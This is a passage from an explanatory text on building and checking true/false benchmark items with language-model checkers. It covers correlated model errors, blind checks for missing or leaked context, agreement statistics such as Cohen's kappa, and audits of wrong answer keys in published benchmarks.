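Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the statement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The paper also analyzed a leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, where the figures were 42% and 13%.

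Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 points more often, depending on the leaderboard, and sharing an architecture added almost 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

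Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option can be much more plausible than the others. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both answer a question correctly appear to share a mistake if the key is wrong.

With true/false statements there is only one way to be wrong, so the useful measure is how often two checkers accept the same false statement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this with 15 open models from five families. It compared families using verdicts that simple classifiers read from the models' internal activations, not the models' written replies. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8%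 and 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share was slightly higher for models from different families.

The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each checker is wrong. When two checkers have different false confirmation rates, p₁ and p₂, the earlier formula for correlated checkers becomes

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 9.8% when ρ = 0.36 and 8.2% when ρ = 0.26. Replacing one of them with a checker that accepts only 10% lowers this share to 6.3%, even at the higher correlation. In the experiment, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset. A builder should therefore choose a second checker mainly by its measured false confirmation rate, and secondarily by its family.

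Models from different developers can also lack the same facts. *HALLMARK* includes a test with 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, which many of the models hadn't seen in training. Eight of the twelve models, from six developers, flagged 60% to 89% of these papers as false. GPT-5.1 flagged 76%, compared with 41% of the older papers in the main test. A majority vote among these eight models would probably have rejected most of these recent papers.

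Outside information helped much more, as long as the checker used it carefully. GPT-5.1 alone detected 84% of the false entries in the main test. When it could search databases itself, it detected 97% but also flagged 48% of the real entries, because it tended to treat one missing record as proof that an entry was invented. When a lookup program checked every entry first and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1, the two together also detected 97% and flagged only 4% of the real entries. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so it may do less well elsewhere.

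### The same model, another model or a panel

The check should at least run in a fresh session, which removes the earlier instructions and reasoning. This takes little extra compute because the checker needs only a few short texts. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Mancoridis and colleagues compared fresh sessions with checks in the original conversation, so their results don't show how large the benefit is.

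How much it helps to use a different model as the checker depends on how many faults come from gaps in the generator's knowledge. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, 40 because of slips and 60 because of knowledge gaps that the reference doesn't cover. Suppose also that a checker approves 20% of the faulty items it has the knowledge to recognize and 90% of the others. The same model in a fresh session approves 62 faulty items, 8 with slips and 54 from knowledge gaps. A different model that shares half the gaps approves 41, of which 8 have slips, 27 come from the shared gaps and 6 come from the other gaps.

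The builder could instead improve the reference, for example by listing every planet with rings. If this covers 50 of the 60 gaps, the original model approves 8 slips, 10 of the covered gaps and 9 of the remaining ones. With 96% of the 900 sound items approved, the results are:

| Check | Faulty items approved | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | 62 | 6.7% |
| Another model | 41 | 4.5% |
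| Same model, fuller reference | 27 | 3.0% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a self-check with a good answer key can be better than a check by another model with a poor one. A complete answer key is often hard to write, however. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment supports the value of a good key, since an expert's answer greatly improved GPT-4o's grading on questions it couldn't answer itself.

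Using several models as judges adds less independent information than the number of judges suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation ρ, then n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.3. The voting rule also matters, because a majority vote among lenient judges can approve more faulty items than one of them would alone.

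A panel may be more useful for choosing which items people should read. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, the two classifiers disagreed on about 40% of the items that the better one got wrong. Reviewers who read only the disputed items would see many of the errors but miss the other 60%, on which both classifiers agreed.

A self-check in a fresh session is reasonable for questions like the falling ball, where the reference is enough to judge both statements, if the check catches errors reliably in a test. When a false statement depends on facts outside the reference, the builder should use a different model as the checker, as Liu and colleagues did by never letting a model review its own variants. If both models are likely to lack those facts, looking them up will help more than adding a third model.

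## Checking that the context contains the essential background

A label that follows from the reference answer can still be wrong for the finished item, because the model under test is given only the context and the statement. In the falling-ball prompt, the checker must therefore also decide whether the context contains the essential background. This is harder than confirming a label, because the checker has to work out what information a reader would lack without the reference question.

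### How much background is enough

A context contains the essential background if it determines whether the statement is true or false, even if a reader needs general knowledge to work out which. Let C be the context, s the statement, and K the facts and laws of nature that hold regardless of what the item describes. Then C contains the essential background if C and K together imply either s or its negation.

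Without the words "from rest", the context for the falling ball fails this test, because the reader can't work out the ball's initial velocity from physics alone. If the ball were thrown upward at 15 m/s from a height of 20 m, it would reach the ground after 4 seconds, because 20 + 15 × 4 − 5 × 4² = 0, and the "false" statement would be true. If it were thrown downward at the same speed, it would land after 1 second and both statements would be false.

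A context can also contain too much. If it includes "It lands after 2 seconds", both labels are right, but a model can get them by reading the context, without working out the answer.

| Context | "After 2 seconds" | "After 4 seconds" | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| without "from rest" | undetermined | undetermined | which assumption the model makes |
| complete | true | false | physics |
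| complete, plus "It lands after 2 seconds" | true | false | reading |

Essential background also doesn't always include everything needed to work out the answer. The complete context leaves out the formula ½gt², as it should if the builder wants to test physics. The statement "Europa is a moon of Jupiter" needs no context. A context that let the reader work it out would have to describe Europa's orbit, and the item would then test reading instead of knowledge. In a logic puzzle, the context does have to contain all the information, because the difficulty lies in combining it.

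The harm from a leaked answer depends on the benchmark's purpose. Tests of sycophancy and honesty need statements that the model can judge correctly, so a leak matters less in these tests, although it may make a false claim easier to resist.

### Why a checker with the question in view can miss a gap

In the falling-ball prompt, the words "drops a ball from rest" appear a few lines above the context. If the context omits them, the checker still has the information and may not flag that a later reader won't. To catch the omission, it has to check the context for each condition in the question.

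*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can detect omitted information. They did poorly, and fewer omissions made the task harder, so a context that lacks only "from rest" may be a hard case. Placeholders where text was missing helped a lot, but a generator that omits a condition leaves no placeholder. Newer models are probably better at this.

A second text in the prompt can also distract the judge model from the text it is judging. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. This is only weak evidence about checking contexts, because that judge was looking for errors in summaries, and references did help on questions with a single answer.

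### A blind check

The obvious remedy is to hide the reference question and answer. In a blind check, the checker sees only the context and the statement, as the model under test will. The following prompt is an illustration:

> Context: A ball falls from a height of 20 m. There is no air resistance, and g = 10 m/s².
>
> Statement: The ball reaches the ground after 4 seconds.
>
> You may use general knowledge, but assume nothing about this case that the context does not state. Try to describe two situations that fit the context, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. If both exist, name the missing condition.

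A good checker would describe a ball thrown upward at 15 m/s and a ball dropped from rest, and name the starting speed as the missing condition. Once the context includes "from rest", the thrown ball no longer fits. Asking for both situations makes it harder for the checker to adopt the usual reading without identifying the assumption behind it.

A blind check can't show that the context matches the question. If the generator changed the height to 30 m, the context would still be complete, and only a checker with the question could spot the error, so the builder needs both kinds of check. A blind checker may also report a gap because it lacks a fact or invents a far-fetched situation, such as a ball landing on a ledge.

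The case for this prompt rests on reasoning, since the closest experiments hide something other than the reference question. *HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, had a model judge whether retrieved passages were useful for answering medical questions, and validated the labels partly with a version that hid the correct answer. One question was which disease causes severe anaemia at birth. A passage linking a disease to severe anaemia is on topic, but it doesn't settle the question unless it also says the symptoms can be present at birth.

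### Gaps that a blind checker fills by itself

A model can still fill a gap with its own assumptions when the question is hidden. *RealFin* (2026) removed necessary conditions from financial questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the above". Accuracy fell sharply because models often still chose a specific option. More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. In examples from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), models without a reasoning stage soon noticed that a premise was missing, while reasoning models wrote very long replies and based their answers on an assumption they had made.

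Models can also fill gaps from memory. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. The models had to record each person's occupation, age and country using only the text, or answer that they couldn't tell. When the text contradicted what a model knew about the celebrity, all three followed the text. When the text left out these details, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly declined to give them, but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17% of cases. For example, it classified "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" as being about an entertainer. It never did this with invented names.

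Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 359 unsupported answers, 354 were true of the celebrity, so comparing a checker's answers with known facts wouldn't reveal that the context didn't support them. To find such answers, a builder has to give the checker deliberately incomplete contexts and see whether it flags the missing information.

The rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it from 17% to 26%, and a promised bonus for specific answers raised it to 29%. A reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name reduced it to zero, and replacing the name with a placeholder did the same. Benchmark builders can use ordinary names in invented situations and avoid prompts that make "undetermined" sound like a failure. They can't mask the name in a statement about a real person, because the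 name is part of the essential background.

### How well models judge whether a context suffices

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested models on a closely related task, judging whether a context is sufficient to answer a question. They call a context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it. The judge doesn't need to see the correct answer, and the context may support a wrong one.

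The researchers labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, including difficult ones in which the context was closely related to the question but didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels with one worked example in its prompt, and with 87% when given only instructions. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient contexts with the example and 7 without it. Four of 53 is a false confirmation rate of 7.5%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 18%.

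Two methods that were given the correct answer did worse. A model that tested whether the context implied that answer agreed with 83% of the labels, and a search for the answer in the text agreed with 81%. These methods were simpler, and a context can contain enough information to support an answer other than the recorded one, so the results don't prove that seeing the answer hurts.

Later results were less encouraging. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) tested the same kind of prompt with GPT-4o on 11 datasets and measured accuracies from 59% to 88%. GPT-4o did best when the task was to find particular facts, and worse when the answer depended on a longer chain of facts or an inference.

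Many of the errors came from disagreement about how much inference to allow. One question was who owns the rail lines in Victoria. The dataset's builders had removed "government-owned" from the passage, but the passage still listed the companies that run the trains. The model inferred that these companies own the lines and accepted the context. Its judgements also changed from run to run. According to another passage, a tour raised Metallica's 2004 earnings to $43.1 million, and the question was how much the band earned from the tour. The model accepted the passage in one run but rejected it in another because the total might include other income.

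Jain and Garimella asked a model five times what was missing from the context, took the most representative reply, and had GPT-4o check whether that information was really absent. This raised accuracy from 59% to 72% on one set of multi-step questions. On FaithEval, the dataset with the rail question, accuracy fell from 78% to 58% because the check allowed reasonable inferences. With a prompt that required explicit matches, it rose to 90%. A benchmark builder therefore has to decide whether the check may infer "from rest" from "A ball falls from a height of 20 m", and put that decision in the prompt.

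*SkillPager* (2026) measured a model's agreement with human labels on a more practical task, judging whether excerpts from a set of instructions contained the steps and constraints needed for a request. The majority of three model verdicts matched those labels in 82% of 96 cases. Agreement was 85% when the three verdicts were unanimous and 79% when they were split, so unanimity was only a weak sign that the judge was right. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites an experiment by Atanasova and colleagues in which models' ability to notice insufficient evidence depended on which information the researchers had removed.

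A builder needs to change the prompts from this research before using them on statements. If a prompt asks only whether the context supports a statement, a false statement would fail even when its context is complete. The prompt in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking whether the evidence is enough to either support or refute a claim, with both counting equally.

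Ambiguity also affects questions and statements differently. Suppose a context describes Mia from New York, who plays basketball, and Mia from California, who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues consider this context sufficient for the question of which sport Mia plays, because it covers both readings. The context would still not determine whether "Mia plays basketball" is true, since the statement is true of one Mia and false of the other.

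The most important difference between sufficient context and essential background is that sufficient context has to provide the answer. If a builder applied that standard to "Europa is a moon of Jupiter", the generator would have to add to the context the very fact the item is meant to test. A prompt for essential background should request only the conditions and references that the statement needs.

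A model's correct judgment of a statement also doesn't show that the context is complete. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, partly through memory and lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are even more common with true/false statements.

### Statements that remain ambiguous

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a form of blind check to clean data from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each entry in these benchmarks pairs a statement with a document that may or may not support it. A model classified each statement as verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable without seeing the document. For example, "This is not considered overpopulation" fails because nothing identifies "this". Keeping only the verifiable statements removed about 42% of the entries.

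That figure isn't an estimate of how many statements were faulty, because the filter also removed opinions and Seo and colleagues made it strict, accepting that it would discard some good statements. In samples of 100 per benchmark, it kept between 15 and 94.

Many problems remained after this filter. Four models judged the surviving 1,749 entries using the documents, and three other model judges selected cases where well-reasoned verdicts contradicted the recorded labels. People then examined 344 entries and classified 159 as ambiguous and 117 as mislabeled, together about 16% of the 1,749. The true share could be higher, because nobody read the other entries, or lower, because the reviewers were judging a model's written reasoning and may have been persuaded by it.

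The filter could miss these cases because a statement can be clear alone but ambiguous when read with its document. The most common cause, at 38% of the ambiguous entries, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. Another 30% had wording with several meanings, 20% depended on knowledge that a reader might not have, and 10% depended on how precise a number had to be. A reader might not know that g equals 9.8 m/s², for example, so the context for the falling ball includes a value for g.

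Most models resolved the ambiguity by judging the statement supported. Without worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 did so for 87% of the entries with incomplete documents, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 58%. With examples, these shares fell to 60% and 40%. The models couldn't label an entry ambiguous, which is another reason to let a checker answer "undetermined".

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous entries also changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, dropped from second place to fifth out of nine, behind larger models it had appeared to beat.

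*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that extracts factual claims from long answers. Claimify flags a sentence as ambiguous unless a group of readers would probably agree on its meaning given the surrounding text. To interpret "They will update the policy next year", for example, readers need to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and when the sentence was written. This standard would also help a blind checker ignore far-fetched situations such as the ball on a ledge.

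Claimify's accuracy of 91.8% measures how often the system correctly decided whether a sentence contains a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson didn't measure the accuracy of these flags. The share of sentences flagged ranged from 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3 to 5.4% with Mistral Large. They warn that the system may fail to flag a missing date. For example, "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no unclear phrase, but its truth depends on the period.

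Their test of missing context is more useful to a benchmark builder. They argue that an omission matters only if filling it in would change the verdict. "The court" in a sentence about halting the 2000 Florida recount can only be the US Supreme Court, so naming it wouldn't change the verdict. But "John Smith supports government regulations" may seem false if Smith was talking about electric vehicles and opposes regulation elsewhere. To find such cases, they had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, then had a fact-checking system search for evidence on both versions. The two verdicts differed for about 12% of Claimify's claims, though some of these differences may have come from the search results.

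A builder could also have the checker judge both a statement and a fuller version written from the reference question, then compare the verdicts. This would catch a missing date if the checker assumed the wrong year. It would not catch the omission of "from rest" if the checker assumed that the ball started at rest, because both versions would get the same verdict. Whether that omission is a fault depends on how strict the builder wants to be.

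### Keeping the answer out of the context

Checking for missing background tends to make the generator write more, which increases the risk of giving the answer away. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions about facts from Wikipedia. They used one prompt to add details that a question needed, such as changing "Who produced" to "Which company produced" when the answer was Netflix, and to reject any question that could only be fixed by adding a revealing clue.

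With the next prompt, the model removed details that helped a reader answer but weren't needed to identify what the question was about. It would delete "defending champion" from a question about which "defending champion team" met the Detroit Red Wings in the 1966 Stanley Cup Finals, because those words reveal that the team had won the year before. It would keep the singer's name after an album title that other albums might share. The model could only delete words and make small grammatical repairs, so it couldn't introduce new errors by rephrasing.

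A detail that makes a question easier can also be necessary to give it only one right answer. For example, several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question about one of them also has to name its director, Paola Cortellesi.

Calderon and colleagues then used a filter that comes close to a blind check. A model with access to Google Search answered each question without seeing the Wikipedia text or the recorded answer. The pipeline dropped the question if the response included a request for clarification, several answers or a distinction between interpretations. This filter removed 10.6% of the questions in the first group. People later examined 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and discarded 43 of them. They also found 3 errors among 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed. The filters had missed these faults, and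 nobody measured how many of the removed questions were sound.

For true/false items, a builder could check whether the context leaks the answer by using a model that compares texts well but can't solve the problem. If such a model can tell from the context whether "The ball reaches the ground after 2 seconds" is true, the context probably states the answer. Kumar and colleagues used a small model that only tests whether a statement follows from a text. Given the source, it found 93% of the marked errors in one kind of text, about as many as a large language model did. But it did little better than guessing on summaries that paraphrased their source, so this check could miss a paraphrased leak.

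Another option is to delete parts of the context. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) did this to create problems with missing information. It removed one sentence containing a number and asked a model whether the problem was still solvable. The sentence counted as redundant if the problem was still solvable and essential if it was not. For the falling ball, a builder would have to delete one condition at a time, because the first sentence contains both "from rest" and the height.

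The deletion test can also show that the context gives away the answer. If a context is complete but doesn't include the answer, a reader can't judge the statements once "from rest" is removed. If the context also includes "It lands after 2 seconds", a reader can still judge both statements without "from rest", the height or the value of g. When every condition seems redundant, the builder should look for a sentence that reveals the answer.

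## Comparisons with human review

Benchmark builders who compare a model's labels with human ones usually report agreement above 90%. A checker can reach that figure and still miss most of the faults if the sample contains few of them. Human reviewers miss faults too, especially when they see the proposed label or don't know the subject well.

### How often people agree with the labels

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 claims from reviews of conference papers, such as the claim that a method outperforms all its rivals. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the discussion between authors and reviewers and labeled each claim as supported, partly supported, not supported or not determined. Two people with training in computer science independently labeled 300 of the claims and settled their differences by discussion. Their final labels matched the dataset's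 for 271 of the 300 claims (90.3%).

| People's label | Dataset: supported | Dataset: partly supported | Dataset: not supported | Dataset: not determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 65 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 77 |
| Partly supported | 2 | 102 | 3 | 0 | 107 |
| Not supported | 1 | 7 | 69 | 1 | 78 |
| Not determined | 1 | 0 | 2 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 69 | 117 | 76 | 38 | 300 |

Only three claims switched between "supported" and "not supported". Twenty of the 29 disagreements involved "partly supported", which should come up less often with statements written to be definitely true or false.

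A person chose the final label for 320 of the dataset's 800 claims, though, because GPT-5-mini and Claude disagreed on them. If the same proportion holds for the 300 claims, the models alone chose about 180 of those labels. In the worst case, all 29 labels that people disagreed with were among these 180, and people agreed with only 84% of the models' labels.

The models also labeled the same 800 claims using the papers themselves, again with a person settling disputes. These labels matched the discussion-based labels for only 175 claims (22%). The 90.3% therefore probably reflects a shared reading of the discussions and is weak evidence about what the papers contain. Similarly, if a person and a checker both rely on a reference answer, their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

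Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues studied a task closer to checking against an answer key. Their judge agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 annotations by 11 people, and agreement ranged from 96.3% to 99.4% across 15 question sets.

They also looked for the causes of the 80 disagreements. A third involved answers that a reader could reasonably judge either way, and 22% involved long answers that confused the judge. Human and model misreadings of the texts were about equally common, at 19% and 17%.

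### Why high agreement can hide missed faults

Two reviewers who label items independently will agree on some of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

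In the table above, 69 of the 300 claims are labelled "supported" in the dataset, and the human reviewers labelled 77 "supported". By chance, both labels would be "supported" for 69/300 × 77/300 = 5.9% of the claims. Adding the corresponding figures for the other three labels gives a total chance agreement of pₑ = 28.0%, so κ = (0.903 − 0.280)/(1 − 0.280) = 0.87.

Reviewers agree by chance much more often when one label is very common. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), two people reviewed 50 of a model's verdicts. They agreed on 94%, but kappa was only 0.68, which implies they would have agreed on about 81% by chance.

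When a dataset has few faults, a checker can agree with the correct labels on nearly every item and still miss most of the faults. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are faulty, and a checker approves 970 of the 980 sound items and 15 of the 20 faulty ones. It agrees with the correct labels on 97.5% of items, but its false confirmation rate is 75%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.27. A checker that approved every item would reach 98% agreement, with a kappa of 0.

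The 97.5% agreement that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured is much better evidence, because about 43% of the answers in their study were wrong, averaged over the question sets. If the human-reviewed sample had the same mix, the false confirmation rate was at most about 6% (2.5/43), which is the rate if every disagreement was a wrong answer that the judge accepted.

Kappa doesn't distinguish false confirmations from false rejections. Publishing the full table of counts, as Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues did, lets readers calculate both.

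### Reviewing only the disputed labels

Human review is cheaper if people read only the items on which models disagree. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 12,726 synthetic product descriptions in four languages. Each item pairs a description with a claimed property of the product, which the description may confirm, contradict or leave open. If a description says that a laptop stand has a silver finish but doesn't give its weight, "color: silver" is correct, "color: black" is incorrect, and "weight: 1.2 kg" is unknown. These three labels correspond to true, false and undetermined.

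The generation process gave each item an intended label. Seven models then judged each item with three different prompts, producing 21 verdicts per item. For 11,310 items (88.9%), the majority verdict matched the intended label, and the researchers accepted it without human review. One expert settled the other 1,416.

The disputes helped the expert find errors, since 946 of the 1,416 disputed labels (67%) were wrong. "Incorrect" labels were the least reliable, with at least 21% wrong, compared with 3% of "correct" labels. This again suggests that false content was harder to produce than true content.

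Scarinci and colleagues report that the panel agreed with experts on 95.0% of the items, but that figure counts all 11,310 accepted labels as agreements, although people never looked at most of them. On the 1,416 items that the expert settled, the panel was right 786 times, or 56%. Those were the hardest items, so 56% understates the panel's overall accuracy, but the 95.0% mostly reflects how the researchers defined agreement.

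Reviewing only disputes can't reveal errors that the generator shares with most of the judges. Such errors are likely because the 21 judges' mistakes were so correlated that the judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. To look for shared errors, a person audited 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12 (3.0%). All 12 were among the 300 labels on which at least one judge had dissented; the judges were unanimous on the other 100.

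When weighted by how common unanimous and split verdicts were, the audit results imply that 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong. These wrong labels make up about 2.1% of the whole dataset, assuming the expert was right about every disputed item.

### Wrong answer keys in published benchmarks

Disagreement between models and an answer key can also reveal errors in the key, as long as the models answer without seeing it. A checker that follows the key would approve those errors. Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong keys in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged the 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key.

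GPT-5.4 then searched official vulnerability databases and other authoritative sources to check 998 of the flagged questions.

| Result of the search | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong and the models' answer is right | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both are wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One of the wrong answer keys gives 60 bytes as the total length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The models correctly answered 52.

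The two people upheld 46 of the 50 verdicts they reviewed. They found that GPT-5.4 was wrong on two of the others, and they couldn't settle the remaining two from the sources. This human check is important because GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers raised the flags, so it could have confirmed its own mistakes.

The 23.8% applies only to flagged questions and isn't the error rate of the benchmarks. Deleting every flagged question would have removed nearly three questions with a correct key for each confirmed error. False flags may be less common elsewhere. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used models to choose which entries in two logic datasets people should relabel. This strategy depends on models rarely flagging correct entries, and the paper recommends checking that they do so on a small labeled sample before using the strategy on new data.

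One of the disputed cybersecurity items is the true/false statement that a flaw letting attackers tamper with database queries could also let them run their own code. The answer key is "true". GPT-5.4 judged the statement false because the official record contains no evidence that attackers could run code. But missing evidence doesn't prove the statement false, so "undetermined" may be the better label.

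Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 very difficult questions, has many more faults. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked subject experts to review the questions, answers and explanations. They also compared the recorded answers with repeated attempts by several models. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team corrected 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

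Many of the 1,143 corrections affected only the explanation, so the number of wrong answer keys is smaller. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points (from 14.4% to 52.5%) on text questions with a corrected question or answer, and by 10.0 points on all text questions. If the corrections caused the whole increase, they affected about 26% of the text questions (10.0/38.0). Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same share. Some of these corrections changed only the wording or notation of the question.

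One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the fraction of pieces accepted when both models are the same. The answer key had "less than 1", because of small numerical differences between computer operations, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 1.

The corrections may slightly favor the models, because the experts considered the models' answers as part of the evidence. The experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to re-examine a key that models disputed than one that models agreed with.

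Errors are also common in labels that models helped to make. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025). In this benchmark, models calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. To produce the recorded answers, GPT-4 extracted facts from the notes and programs calculated the scores. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value.

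Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers five times, with web search but without the recorded answer. A new answer was usually accepted only if at least four runs agreed. The new answers implied that at least 27% of the recorded ones were wrong or impossible to calculate. For 66 questions, the runs agreed that there was no valid answer given the patient's notes, a fault similar to missing background in a true/false item.

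Physicians then calculated the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions without seeing either version. Their results matched the recalculated answer in 37 cases and the original in 10. Because the sample included only highly disputed questions, the 10 out of 50 match rate understates the overall accuracy of the original answers.

Automatic methods can miss most of the errors when few questions are faulty. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models assign to each option in multiple-choice benchmarks. It included 373 questions from MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, that experts had already reviewed. The experts had marked 9 (2.4%) as flawed, and the automatic signals found 2 to 4 of them.

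Smaller audits also miss errors that the models share with the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong keys in a 28-question statistics exam by reviewing questions on which at most one model agreed with the key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a benchmark of questions about long documents by reviewing those that one system had answered confidently but wrongly according to the key. About 95 further disputes remained because the researchers couldn't prove the key wrong, and the paper acknowledges that the overall error rate is still unknown.

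### What web search and experts add

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of check. It tests whether a model that answers a question correctly also knows related facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote yes/no and multiple-choice questions about each correct answer, such as whether Harvard University is in a particular place.

One model first checked that each question was clear and named its subject instead of using a word like "it". A separate model session then answered the question without seeing the generator's reasoning, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the remaining questions with Google Search. Finally, three experts independently judged whether each question had a definite answer, tested something relevant and sounded natural, and at least two had to approve it.

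Web search can correct false beliefs that the models share, and people can notice that a question has more than one reasonable reading.

The order also reduces the experts' work, because they read only the questions that passed the automatic stages. Even so, with about 15,700 approved questions and three reviews of each, the design required far more human work than most builders can manage. The experts also can't restore a good question that the second model got wrong, because they never see it. Sending them a sample of the rejected questions would give an estimate of how many good ones the automatic stages removed.

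### The limits of human reviewers

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Nearly all the objections to Liu and colleagues' variants came from one rater. Ye and colleagues had one physician answer each disputed question, so their study can't show how often physicians would disagree.

What counts as an error can depend on how strict the reviewer is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 191 errors in the human choices, but only 38 remained when two other models also had to agree. The three models differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling a choice wrong, and human reviewers can differ in the same way.

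On difficult subjects, even experts may be unable to decide whether a label is correct. Zhai and colleagues marked 28% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as uncertain, because judging them would have required unusual assumptions, outside references or specialist knowledge that the team lacked.

Instructions can also prevent reviewers from finding a fault. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests models with misleading texts, had two people review each of 150 sampled items, and they approved 149. The reviewers saw the recorded answer and were told to assume that the source facts were correct. Their approval is good evidence that the texts fit the intended design, but it couldn't reveal a wrong answer key.

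Seeing a proposed label can influence a reviewer's own judgement, an effect called anchoring. In *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' behavior, reviewers read all 1,000 records along with their labels. They changed 165 of the more detailed labels but only 5 of the safe/unsafe labels. The safe/unsafe labels may have been very accurate, or the reviewers may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

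Ye and colleagues hid both answers from the physicians to avoid anchoring. In Scarinci and colleagues' study, the first auditor, who saw the panel's labels, overturned 12 of the 400, while the second, who didn't see them, overturned 5. Anchoring would have made the first auditor overturn fewer labels, not more. But the published counts conflict, because the auditors reportedly disagreed on only 5 items, and totals of 12 and 5 require at least 7 disagreements.

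None of these studies varied only whether reviewers saw the label, so they don't show how strongly anchoring affects people. *PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of numerical errors in papers written by AI agents, provides some related evidence from models. Model auditors that could read the recipes for calculating each number reported 40 errors. A second audit without the recipes disagreed with 17 of them. The recipes may have misled the first auditors, although some of the difference could be ordinary variation between audits.

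That study also had a person recalculate numbers from the original data. The person accepted 6 of the 13 numbers that two model auditors had both called wrong. In three of these cases, the person treated a written entry in a results file as evidence.

Reviewers who can't see the label have to work out the answer themselves, which takes seconds for the falling ball but much longer for a medical score. If a reviewer only has to choose between two models' labels, it takes less work to show both labels in random order and hide which model gave which, as Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues did. Their reviewer could also reject both labels and did so for 26 of the 320 disputed claims.

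### Using a small human sample

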